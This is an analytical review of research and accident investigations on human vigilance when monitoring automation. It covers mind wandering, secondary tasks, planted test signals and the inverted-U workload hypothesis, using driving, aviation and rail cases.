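*Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering* found a clearer connection between mind wandering and performance, but in a task without automation. For about ten minutes, 310 students pressed a key for every digit except 3 and answered 15 probes. Students whose mind wandering increased more during the task also tended to lose accuracy faster, with a correlation of −0.48 between the two changes. Because this correlation compares students with each other, it does not show that a given student made more mistakes while their mind was wandering.

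Comparing the same person's on-task and off-task moments is better because it controls for lasting differences between people, such as skill or willingness to admit to daydreaming. But it doesn't control for changes in the person's state. Someone who is getting sleepy or losing interest may daydream more and respond worse without one causing the other. Brosowsky et al. (2020) investigated whether falling motivation leads to both. In the ten-minute experiment, daydreaming increased less among students who said afterwards that they had been more motivated and interested, though daydreaming may itself have made the task seem dull.

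Another explanation, which Head and Helton argued for in 2016, is that people who know they have just done badly may blame it on mind wandering. Gouraud and colleagues tried to prevent this by scheduling probes independently of what happened in the task, and by letting people answer that they were thinking about their own performance. This explanation also can't account for why, in the 2014 study, pilots who were missing their target reported fewer unrelated thoughts.

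Probes can distort the results in other ways. People may underreport daydreaming, particularly professional pilots with an experimenter sitting behind them. Probes also interrupt the monotony, as do the test signals used to measure spare capacity. People report more mind wandering when probes are further apart, so percentages from different experiments are not directly comparable. Uninterrupted monitors may therefore daydream more than these figures suggest.

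Researchers can avoid these problems by inferring disengagement from what people do. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance during a supervisory task*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) had 12 people supervise an autopilot for about 90 minutes and judge its actions, which came 8 to 92 seconds apart. People responded more slowly after longer waits, and their eye movements changed differently with the length of the wait than with time on the task. This is good evidence that even a minute with nothing to do can slow a monitor's response. But the analysis excluded actions that people didn't respond to, so it doesn't show whether longer waits also led them to miss more. The study also didn't use probes, so it can't show whether people were daydreaming while they waited.

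## Trials of giving monitors something extra to do

Experimenters can test the left side of the inverted U by giving some monitors a moderate extra activity and seeing whether they catch more failures. This is a more direct test than comparing people who happen to be busy or idle. But most trials measured how sleepy people felt or how steadily they steered, and someone can become more alert without getting better at noticing failures.

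### Talking and trivia on a dull drive

The early trials involved people driving by hand. Atchley and Chan (2011) had drivers play a word game during a monotonous simulated drive of about 25 minutes. Drivers kept to their lane better if they started the game late in the drive, but playing throughout did not help.

Atchley, Chan and Gregersen (2014), in *A strategically timed verbal task improves performance and neurophysiological alertness*, extended the drive to 90 minutes. They analysed data from 40 students, ten in each of four groups, after excluding another 29 because of equipment failure or movements that spoiled the brain recordings. In the verbal task, a recorded voice said a word and the driver replied with the first word that came to mind. One group did this only in the last of nine stretches of road, and another at intervals throughout. A third listened to a radio show, and the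 fourth had nothing extra to do.

When the late group began the word game, their side-to-side drift (the standard deviation of lane position) fell from 0.51 to 0.38 metres, while drivers with nothing extra to do finished at 0.55. The late group's brain activity also shifted towards alertness. But like the other groups, they still reported a large loss of engagement over the drive.

Atchley and colleagues concluded that the game has to come at the right time. But the late group apparently played for the entire last stretch, about ten minutes, while the group that had the game throughout spent only two minutes of that stretch playing. The late group may have steered better because they were talking more then, not because the game was new to them.

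Talking also reduced how much drivers remembered of what they passed. Those who played throughout later remembered 34% of the billboards, compared with 64% for those who had nothing extra to do. The late group also remembered 64%, but they had passed most of the billboards before they started talking, so this doesn't show that late talking is harmless.

An earlier master's thesis, *Benefits and Cost of Dual-Tasking in a Vigilance Task* (Chan, 2008), came closer to testing whether drivers notice danger. Thirty students drove for about 25 minutes while playing the word game throughout, only towards the end, or not at all. A parked car pulled out in front of them near the start and again near the end. The three groups were about equally likely to avoid it, but with ten drivers in each, the study could have detected only a large difference.

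Chan also tried the game with 60 students who pressed a key when a rare shape appeared on a screen. Response times rose from 547 to 617 milliseconds among those who started talking after 18 minutes, and from 531 to 597 among those who never talked. Starting a conversation late in the watch therefore didn't prevent the slowing or clearly make it worse.

Trivia games have had similar results. Gershon and colleagues (2009) had ten people drive for 140 minutes with and without a trivia game, which began after an hour. The game made drivers more alert and improved their control of the car, but only while they were playing.

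Steadier steering is weak evidence that a driver would notice a failure. Drivers often hold their lane better while doing an auditory task, but Atchley and colleagues cite research linking phone conversations, including hands-free ones, to slower reactions and a fourfold increase in crash risk. All these drivers were also steering, so they had more to do than someone monitoring automation.

### Phones and quizzes in automated cars

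Researchers then tested whether a conversation or game could prevent the slow braking that follows a period of automated driving. In 2012, Neubauer, Matthews and Saxby reported that drivers who texted or talked while the car drove itself did not show the usual delay when they faced an emergency after taking over.

A larger trial did not confirm this. *Fatigue and Secondary Media Impacts in the Automated Vehicle* (2023) assigned 180 students to nine groups of 20. For the first 40 minutes, they drove by hand, steered while the car controlled its speed, or supervised a car that did both. In each condition, a third played trivia with the experimenter during two ten-minute periods, a third talked on a hands-free phone, and a third did neither. Everyone then drove by hand, and a van pulled out about two minutes later.

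Trivia and phone calls made drivers less tired and, in the two conditions that involved steering, steadier. But drivers who had played or talked braked no sooner for the van and were no more likely to brake at all. Automation had a clearer effect on braking. Of the 60 drivers who had supervised full automation, 13 never braked, compared with three of the 60 who had driven by hand.

The second game or call ended just before the drivers took over. If the benefit lasts only as long as the activity, as in Gershon's trial, it may have worn off before the van appeared, but that would not explain why Neubauer's drivers did better after they took over. The 2023 paper concludes that the benefit is fragile and depends on how people receive the extra work.

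In *The Relationship Between Cell Phone Use And Management Of Driver Fatigue* (Saxby, Matthews and Neubauer, 2017), drivers began a phone conversation shortly after taking over from automation and were still talking when an emergency happened. The conversation steadied their steering somewhat but did not make them brake faster. It also made them worry more about things unrelated to driving and less aware of how badly they were driving. The reduced awareness is particularly concerning because a driver who feels revived by a call may see no need to stop and rest.

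Quizzes have produced conflicting results. In *It's Out of Our Hands Now!* (2017), Jarosch, Kuhnt and colleagues gave 56 BMW employees two simulated rides in a self-driving car. On one ride they answered quiz questions on a tablet, and on the other they touched the screen whenever a lower-case "p" appeared among similar letters. After 25 minutes, the car alerted them to take over because of an accident ahead or a sensor failure in a bend.

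People became sleepier during the letter task but not during the quiz, according to both their own ratings and measurements of their eyelids. Yet they took over equally well after both tasks. With an accident ahead, they took an average of 2.65 seconds after the letter task and 3.14 seconds after the quiz. In the bend, the averages were 2.47 and 2.31 seconds. Neither difference was significant, and there was one crash after each task.

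*Fatigue and Secondary Media Impacts in the Automated Vehicle* reports a similar trial with the opposite result. The quiz made people brake sooner for a crashed car but did not make them feel less sleepy. Feeling alert is therefore an unreliable sign that someone will respond well.

Jarosch's letter task was an extra activity, and it made people sleepier. Adding work can therefore make monotony worse if the work is also monotonous. Neither ride tested the effect of simply watching the road.

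In *From partial and high automation to manual driving* (Naujoks, Höfling and colleagues, 2018), 64 people could use their own phones during automated drives of one or two hours. The length of the drive did not affect how well they took over. This suggests that people can stay ready to take over for two hours if they have something interesting to do, but because everyone could use a phone, the trial can't show whether the phones helped.

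These trials provide little evidence about missed failures. Jarosch's participants received an alert, so they did not have to notice the problem themselves. In the 2023 trial, people supervising the automation had to watch for a symbol that signalled a failure and appeared about every ten minutes. Their responses could have shown whether trivia helped or harmed detection, but the published analysis covers only steering and the emergency.

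### Eight questions in 45 minutes

Mishler and Chen tested how well people spotted hazards, which were oncoming cars that crossed the centre line. An oncoming car appeared about every two seconds, and 68 of the 1,350 were hazards. One group of participants answered eight spoken general-knowledge questions at unpredictable moments, such as whether January is the first month of the year. Another answered eight questions about the road, such as whether the speed limit was 55 miles per hour. The control group was asked no questions.

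People who answered general-knowledge questions missed an average of 1.4 of the 68 hazards, compared with 3.7 in each of the other groups (detection rates of 98.0% and 94.5%). They were better at distinguishing hazards from ordinary cars and more willing to respond, but they did not respond faster. Both kinds of question required a yes or no answer and took about the same time, and neither coincided with a hazard.

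This is the best evidence from these trials that extra activity can help people detect problems, but it is less clear that the questions worked by relieving underload. Eight short questions add very little work to a 45-minute drive, and people who answered the general-knowledge questions did not rate their workload as higher. The questions may have helped by briefly interrupting the monotony or by bringing people's attention back when their minds had wandered. Short breaks from monitoring have a similar benefit.

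The failure of the road questions also counts against the idea that any extra work will help. Mishler and Chen suggest that the questions made people more engaged but also competed for their visual attention, since the signs and other objects they had to look for were on the right side of the road, while the hazards came from the opposite lane. This is plausible, but this group's detection rate was nearly identical to the control group's, so the benefit and the harm would have had to cancel almost exactly.

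### Long watches with time to spare

During a long watch, people often find their own extra activities. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013), by Mary Cummings and colleagues, people supervised several simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours, and the system needed their input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. On average, they were distracted for almost half the session.

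The best performer paid attention for most of the session. The second-best scored only 1% lower despite being distracted for almost a third of the time, and regularly switched back to the task, often enough to help the automation when needed. Four of the top five were distracted for more than a third of the session.

This suggests that regular checking can be enough when a system needs help infrequently. However, Cummings and colleagues did not assign people to be distracted or attentive, so the study can't show that distraction helped. Skilled participants may have done well while paying less attention. The overall score also covered the whole job of running the vehicles, so a person who checked every few minutes could score well but still miss a ten-second failure.

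Jason Slagle and Matthew Weinger studied anaesthesia staff at work in *Effects of Intraoperative Reading on Vigilance and Workload during Anesthesia Care in an Academic Medical Center* (2009). Observers recorded what the staff did during 172 operations. Staff read during 60 of them, for about a quarter of the time they were keeping the patient anaesthetised. They did not read while putting the patient to sleep or waking the patient up.

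The researchers tested vigilance by measuring how quickly staff responded to an alarm light that came on at random. Staff responded about as quickly while reading as at other times or in operations where nobody read. Their workload was lower while reading, which suggests they chose quiet moments to read.

Reading therefore did not measurably harm or improve vigilance. It remains unclear whether reading relieves underload, because the periods without reading were busier. A fairer test would compare people who read with people who only watched during equally quiet periods. Noticing a light is also easier than noticing a gradual change in a patient's condition, so reading might impair only the latter.

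### Planted test signals

An employer can give monitors more failures to find instead of a separate activity. In *Artificial "Signals" as an Aid to an Inspection Task* (1964), R. T. Wilkinson added artificial signals to an inspection task and found that they could improve detection of the real ones when people learned how well they had done on the artificial ones.

Airport security uses the same idea in a practice called threat image projection. Software inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. After the screener decides whether the bag needs a search, the machine reveals that the threat was artificial. The system also shows managers how often each screener misses the inserted threats. Screeners almost never encounter a real bomb, so it is hard to measure whether the practice helps them detect one.

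Planted signals make failures less rare for the monitor. Suppose one event in 10,000 is a real failure and the stakes on a failure are 50 times those on a normal event. The best response criterion, β, is then about 200, so the monitor should report a failure only on very strong evidence. If the employer plants a test failure in one of every 100 events and treats missing it as seriously as missing a real one, the best β falls to about 2. The monitor should then report much weaker signs of trouble, and will catch more real failures but also raise more false alarms.

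Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found support for this explanation in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*. People missed many more targets when targets were rare, mainly because they had become less willing to report them. Several attempts to correct this failed, but short bursts of frequent targets with full feedback helped people stay more willing to report targets after they became rare again and the feedback stopped.

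Feedback may account for part of the benefit, since accuracy scores alone slowed the vigilance decrement in two of Robison's three 2026 experiments. Planted signals can also give people a reason to keep looking, because those who stop will soon learn that they missed one. None of these explanations requires the monitor to have been underloaded. Planted signals can help even a screener who is busy with a steady stream of bags, so their success is weak evidence that low workload causes misses.

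The method has limits when people monitor an automated system. Engineers can plant only the kinds of failure they have thought of, and people may get better at finding those without getting better at finding others. The tests must also not disturb the real process. A monitor who has seen hundreds of tests might assume that a real failure is another test and respond slowly, so monitors should have to respond fully to each failure before learning whether it was a test.

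### Which activities help

How interesting an activity is seems to matter as much as how demanding it is. Oron-Gilad, Ronen and Shinar (2008) tested three activities on 12 professional truck drivers, who also drove with music and with nothing extra to do. Trivia kept their driving from getting worse. A reaction-time task was the least demanding of the three but made them sleepier, while a memory task slowed their driving and made them more tired. The drivers mostly preferred trivia.

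The memory task's poor result fits laboratory findings. Mishler and Chen cite experiments by Helton and Russell in which people's detection of a rare letter declined more steeply when they also had to remember words or locations. Mishler and Chen observe that helpful activities tend to be brief, occasional and separate from the main task, while harmful ones tend to be continuous and to use working memory.

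Activities that use a different sense from the monitoring are probably safer, but the benefit isn't guaranteed. Someone can listen to a question while watching the road but has to look away to take a quiz on a tablet. The billboard results show that even talking can reduce what people take in visually, and a phone conversation did not help in an emergency even though it used a different sense.

Young recommends extra tasks that relate to the main one, such as having drivers describe the traffic aloud. A trial by Pop and colleagues (2012), cited by Mishler and Chen, supports this. When people monitoring air traffic had to click on each aircraft as it entered the airspace, their detection no longer declined over time. Mishler and Chen's road questions also related to driving but did not help, perhaps because they made people look away from the hazards, while clicking made people look at the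 aircraft they had to monitor. If so, relating to the main task is not enough, and an extra task should also direct attention to where a failure would appear. Young also suggests giving people back manual control from time to time.

Timing is harder to get right. The benefits of trivia seem to end when the game ends, so it helps only if it is under way at or shortly before a failure. But an activity at that moment may also distract the person, which is how complacency arises when people have other tasks to do. A brief question every few minutes carries less risk than a long conversation.

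An activity that people can drop at once reduces this risk only if something prompts them to drop it. The anaesthesia staff had an alarm light, and Jarosch's participants had an alert. A car can pause a game when it detects heavy traffic or a need for help, but it can't do so for a failure it has not detected, which is the kind of failure for which the human monitor is most needed.

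## Accident reports and operating records from aviation and rail

Unlike the experiments, accident investigations and operating records cover people who have done the same quiet job for years with lives at stake. But investigators work backwards from an accident, which makes it hard to tell whether low workload caused it.

### Seventy-seven minutes out of contact

On 21 October 2009, Northwest Airlines flight 188 flew past its destination, Minneapolis, at 37,000 feet with 144 passengers on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the flight in its *Brief of Incident* (2010). At 18:57 the pilots acknowledged an instruction to change radio frequency, but they never checked in with the next controller. They did not transmit again until 20:12, and reached the right controller two minutes later.

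During the silence, controllers called the pilots repeatedly and the airline's dispatchers sent at least eight text messages. Each message lit a green alert on a screen that both pilots could see. When investigators repeated the flight in a simulator, the simulator also displayed messages to enter landing data and, after the descent should have begun, to slow down. None of these alerts made a sound. At about 20:01 the real aircraft passed the last point on its programmed route, and the autopilot held its heading. The pilots realised what had happened only when a flight attendant called to ask when they would land.

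The pilots told investigators that after their meal they began discussing the airline's new system for choosing work schedules. Both opened laptops, which company rules prohibited, and the first officer taught the captain how to use the system. The captain thought this took about 15 minutes, or a fifth of the silence. The NTSB concluded that conversation and activities unrelated to flying had distracted the pilots from monitoring the radio, the instruments and the progress of the flight. It did not mention boredom or low workload.

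The quiet flight gave the pilots a chance to open their laptops, which they would hardly have done during a landing. Once absorbed in the lesson, however, they were no longer idle but busy with a demanding task that took their eyes and thoughts off the aircraft. It is unclear whether the quiet also made them look for something to do, because the captain's schedule required him to commute more often, which gave him a pressing reason to discuss it. The case is therefore good evidence that distraction causes missed alerts and weaker evidence that idleness does. The autopilot also worked as designed, so there was no automation failure to detect.

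The pilots may have missed the radio calls partly because they had selected the wrong frequency. When they finally transmitted, they used 132.125 MHz, close to the 132.17 MHz they had accepted at 18:57. If they had selected the wrong frequency then, most of the controllers' calls could not have reached them, however attentive they were. The NTSB did not draw this conclusion, but it would fit the pilots' recollection of hearing radio chatter without their own call sign. A wrong frequency would not explain why they missed the visual alerts.

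Both pilots said they had slept normally and had not fallen asleep on the flight. Nobody can check this, because the cockpit voice recorder kept only the last 30 minutes of sound and had recorded over the silent period.

The controllers were slow to react too, although they had other traffic to handle. They told investigators that aircraft lost radio contact several times a shift and normally restored it once the airline sent a message. Several assumed this had happened again. The manager in charge at Minneapolis learned of the problem about 20 minutes after the aircraft entered the centre's airspace, although under their handbook controllers were supposed to treat an aircraft as possibly suspicious after five minutes. In signal detection terms, a long run of harmless cases had given the controllers a strict criterion for raising the alarm, which can happen without underload.

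### Forty-nine seconds in a tunnel

A tram accident in south London is one of the few in which official investigators named underload as a probable cause. Early on 9 November 2016, a tram carrying 69 passengers entered a sharp curve near Sandilands at 73 km/h. The limit was 20 km/h, and the tram would overturn at any speed above 49 km/h. Seven people died and 19 were seriously injured.

*Overturning of a tram at Sandilands junction, Croydon* (2017), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, describes a driver who needed to do very little for about 49 seconds as he went through a series of tunnels before the curve. No other stretch of the network required so little control for so long. He normally began braking at a gap between two tunnels, 16 seconds before the speed sign, but this time he passed the gap without braking. He braked briefly about eight seconds before the sign, released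 the brake, and braked again only three seconds before the sign.

The RAIB concluded that underload had probably led the driver to lose awareness of the driving task, using "probable" to mean highly likely, with slight uncertainty. It considered a microsleep, a brief, unintended episode of sleep, only "possible", meaning that there was some evidence but much more doubt.

The evidence about sleep is ambiguous. The driver usually slept five and a half to six hours before a shift that started at around 5 a.m. He said he had gone to bed by 10 p.m. the night before, slept well and felt normally rested, but someone manually downloaded a work document to his phone at 11 p.m., and his alarm went off at 3:20 a.m. The investigators inferred a possible microsleep partly from signs that he was short of sleep and partly because they had no other explanation for why he lost awareness on a route he had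 driven for eight years.

The investigators also wrote that underload can impair performance by itself, bring on a microsleep in someone who is not fatigued, or worsen the effects of fatigue. Each of these effects is plausible, but together they make underload fit almost any finding about the driver's sleep. The driver had both a low workload and a shortage of sleep, and one accident cannot show whether either alone would have been enough to cause it.

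Disorientation is another possibility. The driver told police soon afterwards that he had thought he was travelling in the opposite direction. The tunnels looked much the same throughout in the dark, with few landmarks to show drivers where they were. Nine days earlier, another driver had confused the two tunnel gaps, braked late and taken the same curve at more than 45 km/h. Of 59 drivers who answered the investigators' questions about braking in the tunnel, 21 said they had at some time missed their usual braking point. This suggests that the place itself was a hazard, but it does not show whether drivers missed the point because there were few landmarks or because they had too little to do.

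The Sandilands tram accident supports the idea that underload can occur with very little automation, but it doesn't settle Young's question about whether underload exists outside automation. A person was driving the tram, but the investigators thought it more likely than not that he had set a cruise control, which then held the speed through the tunnels. He would normally have let the tram coast, which would also have left him with little to do.

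The driver also had to remember a routine action at a familiar place, whereas someone supervising a machine waits for an unpredictable failure. He had driven round the same curve at least 693 times since the start of 2015, apparently without a comparable accident, so if 49 quiet seconds were enough to cause a loss of awareness, they did so very rarely.

### Other trams and an automatic train

Investigators of similar events have given different explanations. In Melbourne, an empty tram entered a curve at about three times the speed limit and left the intersection out of control. The Victorian Government (2023) concluded that the driver had probably had a microsleep and that disrupted sleep before the shift was the main reason. In Manchester in 2019, a tram ran through a scheduled stop at about 9 mph and passed a stop signal into the path of another tram, whose driver managed to stop. RAIB's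 *Deansgate-Castlefield* (2020) attributes this to a temporary loss of awareness but leaves some doubt about what caused that loss. Both drivers' lapses can be described as a loss of awareness, but they may have had quite different causes.

A collision on the Washington Metro is a closer example of supervisory monitoring. On 22 June 2009, a train was running under automatic control near Fort Totten station when a faulty track circuit failed to detect another train stopped ahead. The control system therefore kept sending the moving train commands to proceed. The operator applied the emergency brake too late, and she and eight other people died. The NTSB blamed the faulty circuit and the transit authority's failure to make sure staff tested for such faults.

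This was the kind of automation failure that a human supervisor is there to catch. But the late braking does not by itself show that the operator was inattentive, because even a fully attentive supervisor can have too little time to respond. To show that underload had delayed her, investigators would need to know when the standing train became visible and how quickly an alert operator would have braked.

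### Crews who were busy with another fault

In two older accidents, crews missed a change in the aircraft's path because they had too much to attend to. On 29 December 1972, the crew of Eastern Air Lines flight 401 were approaching Miami when the light that confirms the nose wheel is down did not come on. They levelled off at 2,000 feet on autopilot and tried to find out whether the wheel or the light was at fault. The aircraft began to descend gradually, and they did not notice. A brief chime warned of the change in altitude, but nobody responded, and the aircraft crashed in the Everglades, killing about a hundred people. The NTSB concluded that the crew had been too preoccupied with the landing-gear problem to monitor the flight instruments.

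On 19 February 1985, one of the four engines on China Airlines flight 006, a Boeing 747, lost power over the Pacific. The autopilot kept trying to hold the aircraft level while the captain concentrated on the engine and falling airspeed. When he disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before he recovered control. The NTSB again blamed preoccupation with a malfunction and added that the captain had relied too much on the autopilot.

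In both accidents, and on Northwest 188, the pilots left the autopilot flying while they attended to something else. The Eastern and China Airlines crews were dealing with a real fault, whereas the Northwest crew had created their own distraction. The laboratory finding that people miss failures when other tasks compete for their attention therefore applies to all three. Underload helps explain only how the Northwest crew came to be distracted.

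Even on the China Airlines flight, fatigue and underload before the engine failure may have contributed, along with overload after it. The engine failed about ten hours after the flight left Taipei, when it was after 2 a.m. there. The crew had been through a long, quiet cruise at a time when they would normally have been asleep, and then suddenly had a problem to deal with.

### What the bulk records can show

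Studying large sets of records avoids the danger of choosing a few memorable accidents. In *Cognitive and Social Psychological Issues in Flight Crew/Automation Interaction* (1994), Mosier, Skitka and Korte examined reports that pilots voluntarily submitted to a confidential NASA system. The researchers suspected that the crew had relied too much on automation in some of the incidents, and 77% of those involved a probable failure of vigilance.

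Mosier and colleagues calculated the 77% from incidents in which overreliance on automation was already suspected, and a crew that relies too much on automation is very likely to look inattentive. The reports also came only from pilots who eventually noticed a problem and chose to write about it. The figure is therefore not the share of all incidents caused by poor vigilance, or the share of failures that pilots missed. It is also weak evidence of whether the pilots had too much or too little to do.

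Air traffic control allows a more direct comparison because traffic is a rough measure of workload that does not depend on whether the controller made a mistake. Stager and Hameluck (1990), in *Ergonomics in Air Traffic Control*, found that most of the Canadian errors they examined happened when workload was low or moderate. A count of errors does not allow for how much time controllers spend at each level of workload, and they may spend most of it in quiet or moderate traffic. Such findings therefore do not by themselves show that quiet periods are dangerous, although writers on underload often treat them as evidence of this.

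The following invented figures show how much the correction can matter:

| Traffic | Aircraft at once | Hours worked | Errors | Errors per 100 hours | Errors per 100 aircraft-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 5 | 800 | 40 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Moderate | 10 | 150 | 12 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Heavy | 20 | 50 | 8 | 16 | 0.8 |

Two-thirds of the errors happen in light traffic, but light traffic has the fewest errors per hour, less than a third of the rate in heavy traffic. Errors per hour per aircraft handled are slightly higher in light traffic than at the other two traffic levels.

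The hourly rate helps managers see when errors are most likely. The share of problems that controllers miss is more relevant to underload, because heavy traffic creates more conflicts between aircraft and so more chances to make an error. Calculating that share requires a record of the conflicts that controllers spotted and resolved, as well as those they missed. Without that record, even an hourly error rate that rises steadily with traffic does not rule out underload.

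Operating records can also omit serious lapses. Some drivers at Croydon told investigators that they had braked hard or used the emergency brake to slow down for the Sandilands curve. None had reported this to managers, mainly because of how they thought managers would react. Formal reports alone would have made the curve look much safer than it was. An anonymous survey helps to fill the gap, but only 59 of the network's 146 drivers answered the question about braking points. Drivers who had had a near miss may also have been more likely to reply.

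### One pilot alone in cruise

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during cruise while the other sleeps. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls this extended minimum-crew operations and has commissioned research on whether it would be as safe as keeping two pilots at the controls.

As part of this work, Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia”*, tested five crews in an Airbus A320 simulator. The captain flew while the first officer slept. This lasted two and a half hours as planned for some crews, but an airport closure ended it after 67 minutes for others. The captains reported more fatigue and boredom while flying alone than before or afterwards, and their workload was lower.

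One would expect this pattern from underload, but the evidence is slight. Three crews had the shortened version, so only two captains completed the full period alone. The participants had also arrived at 3 a.m. and began the solo period at 6:30, so it is hard to separate the effects of being alone from those of an early start. The experimenters did not test whether a lone captain would miss a failure. They staged an engine fire only after the first officer had woken up, and an engine fire triggers a warning.

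*Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) combines these results with a survey, a second simulator study and earlier research. Several pilots in the first simulator study believed they had briefly fallen asleep. A colleague in the next seat might notice this, but a machine could not easily detect it because a pilot in cruise may have no reason to touch the controls for a long time. In an older study, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague had become subtly incapacitated. Cabin crew could check on the lone pilot every 15 minutes, which would also relieve boredom, but they might discover a problem much later than a second pilot would.

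A pilot who has just been woken can give little help in an emergency, because grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes. The lone pilot could therefore go straight from having too little to do to having too much. In the second simulator study, one pilot dealing with a medical emergency chose an unsuitable airport, and nobody noticed the mistake until the other pilot returned. Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody could currently show that the arrangement was as safe as having two pilots.

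EASA has accepted this conclusion and says its rulemaking will concentrate on new cockpit technology for crews of two. It may still consider smaller crews if that technology is shown to be beneficial. According to *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025), the agency originally aimed to decide on reduced-crew operations by 2027. Its reasons include drowsiness, the loss of a second person to check decisions, and the pilot's need to use the toilet, so the decision is not an official finding that low workload makes pilots miss failures.

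Sleep is a problem even with two pilots in the cockpit. In a European Cockpit Association survey of some 7,200 pilots, more than three-quarters reported microsleeps (Daleo 2026, *Survey*). The figure does not measure how often these happened, and tired pilots may have been more likely to respond. But it makes sleep a serious alternative to underload as an explanation for any lapse in a quiet cockpit, even when the pilot remembers being awake.

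### Is "complacency" an explanation?

Knowing how a case ended also affects how investigators describe it. A pilot who glances at a laptop looks reckless if the plane then flies past its airport, but may never be noticed if the flight is uneventful. Mind wandering is common among pilots whose flights go well, so finding it before an accident would not show that it caused the accident. To estimate the risk, investigators would need to know how many similar hours passed without harm.

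Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made a more fundamental objection in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004). They argued that terms such as "complacency" and "loss of situation awareness" merely rename the behaviour that needs explaining. An investigator might attribute a pilot's failure to check an instrument to complacency, when the evidence of complacency is that same failure. Nothing could refute such an explanation, and it does not reveal what the pilot was doing or why that seemed reasonable at the time.

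Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that researchers can define these states separately from the accidents they are supposed to explain, and measure them through behaviour, brain activity and ratings. The 1993 complacency experiment supports their case. The experimenters varied the automation's reliability and predicted the effect in advance, so the result could have contradicted their prediction.

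That is a good reason to study complacency in experiments, but it does not justify using the word whenever someone misses a failure. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki had pointed out in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that even a person who divides attention as well as possible will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs. Before calling someone complacent, an investigator must establish how often that person should have checked. Accident reports rarely contain such a standard and usually do not record where the person was looking.

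The same objection applies to underload, and the Sandilands investigators partly answered it. They analysed the workload on different sections of the network and asked drivers how much attention each one demanded. Drivers rated only one short section as less demanding than the one that led to the curve. This gave the investigators evidence of low workload that did not depend on the driver's mistake. They had no comparable evidence that a higher workload would have prevented the mistake. To get it, they would have had to compare lapses on busy and quiet sections with equally sharp curves and equally clear landmarks.

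## How idleness and busyness can both cause missed failures

Molloy and Parasuraman suggested that the results from their three groups formed an inverted U, with workload too low for the group using the simple display (42% of failures caught), about right for the group monitoring only the engine gauges (88%), and too high for the group monitoring the gauges while doing two other tasks (58%). In 1984, Wiener, Curry and Faustina had already looked for such a curve in monitoring.

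Researchers still often treat the inverted U as established. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* (2026) presents it as an earlier finding and explains that moderate workload keeps operators focused while easy tasks bore them. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* (2024) reports an inverted U for performance on MATB, the set of simulated flight tasks that Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment drew on. But an overall score on several tasks can rise because people steer better, even if they miss more failures on the gauges.

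### Was the simple display too easy?

The main objection to Molloy and Parasuraman's reading is that the simple display may not have been easy. People had few things to do, but they had to make fine discriminations quickly and without a break, whereas the gauge task required them to notice when a pointer had settled in the wrong place. People rate tedious vigilance tasks as high in workload (Grier et al., 2003), so the group at the low-workload end of the supposed curve may belong nearer the other end. If watching the gauges alone was the lightest of the three jobs, detection fell as workload rose, and there was no inverted U.

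As a rough check, each group's later detection rate can be divided by its rate in practice, which gives 51% for the simple display, 88% for the gauges alone and 70% for all three tasks. The simple display still comes last, so the change was not just harder to see from the start. However, Hemmerich and colleagues report that detection also declines more during a watch when targets are hard to see, so a hard-to-see change could have produced the poor result even if no one had too little to do.

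### Two ways to miss the same failure

Another explanation does without a single scale of load. To detect a failure, a monitor has to look at the right place while the failure is visible, and then has to recognise it:

chance of detecting = chance of checking in time × chance of noticing once checked

Competing tasks mainly make people check the display less often, while disengagement mainly makes them less likely to notice a failure when they do check, because they are thinking about something else. The invented numbers below show how these two effects could produce the 1996 results.

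| What people did | Checking in time | Noticing once checked | Predicted detection | Actual detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple display only | 0.95 | 0.45 | 43% | 42% |
| Engine gauges only | 0.93 | 0.95 | 88% | 88% |
| Gauges, tracking and fuel | 0.60 | 0.95 | 57% | 58% |

The close fit proves nothing, because each result has two adjustable numbers and many other combinations would fit equally well. If people watching the simple display had often looked away but noticed nearly every change they looked at, the first row would be 0.45 × 0.95, which also gives 43%. If the discrimination was difficult, even people who were trying hard would have noticed few of the changes they looked at.

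The two-step account can also produce an inverted U. Suppose a bored monitor has a 0.95 chance of looking at the display when a failure appears and a 0.45 chance of noticing the failure if they look, so they detect 43% of failures (0.95 × 0.45). A little extra work makes them more alert but takes their eyes off the display some of the time, and detection rises to 56% (0.70 × 0.80). With a lot of extra work they are fully alert but seldom look, and detection falls to 38% (0.40 × 0.95). An inverted U would therefore not show that performance depends on one underlying quantity such as load or arousal.

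The accounts differ over what kind of work to add. If only the amount of load matters, any moderate task should help an idle operator. If checking and noticing matter separately, a task that draws people's eyes to where failures appear can improve both, while an equally demanding task on another screen may do more harm than good.

### How often should a monitor check?

The model of attention in Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of complacency is mostly about how people check automation. People gradually give reliable automation less attention, and as long as nothing seems to go wrong, they have no reason to give it more.

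Checking automation infrequently is a mistake only if the operator should have checked more often, which is why Moray and Inagaki objected to the word "complacency". Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes them as writing that such behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design". SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site, adds that the best rate of checking is very hard to define.

In a simplified case, if a failure stays visible for ten seconds, as in the 1993 experiment, a person who looks at the gauges every ten seconds will catch every failure. Looking every 17 seconds catches about 60%, the figure for checking in the busy group above.

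The value of checking more often depends on how often a check finds a failure. The most reliable automation in the 1992 report failed 12 times an hour, so a failure would be visible on one check in 30. If a machine fails once in 160 hours of work, or about once a month, that falls to one check in 57,600. A check is then worth making only if missing a failure is more than 57,600 times as bad as having to make a check. That may well be true in an airliner, but it is probably not true of a machine that prints labels.

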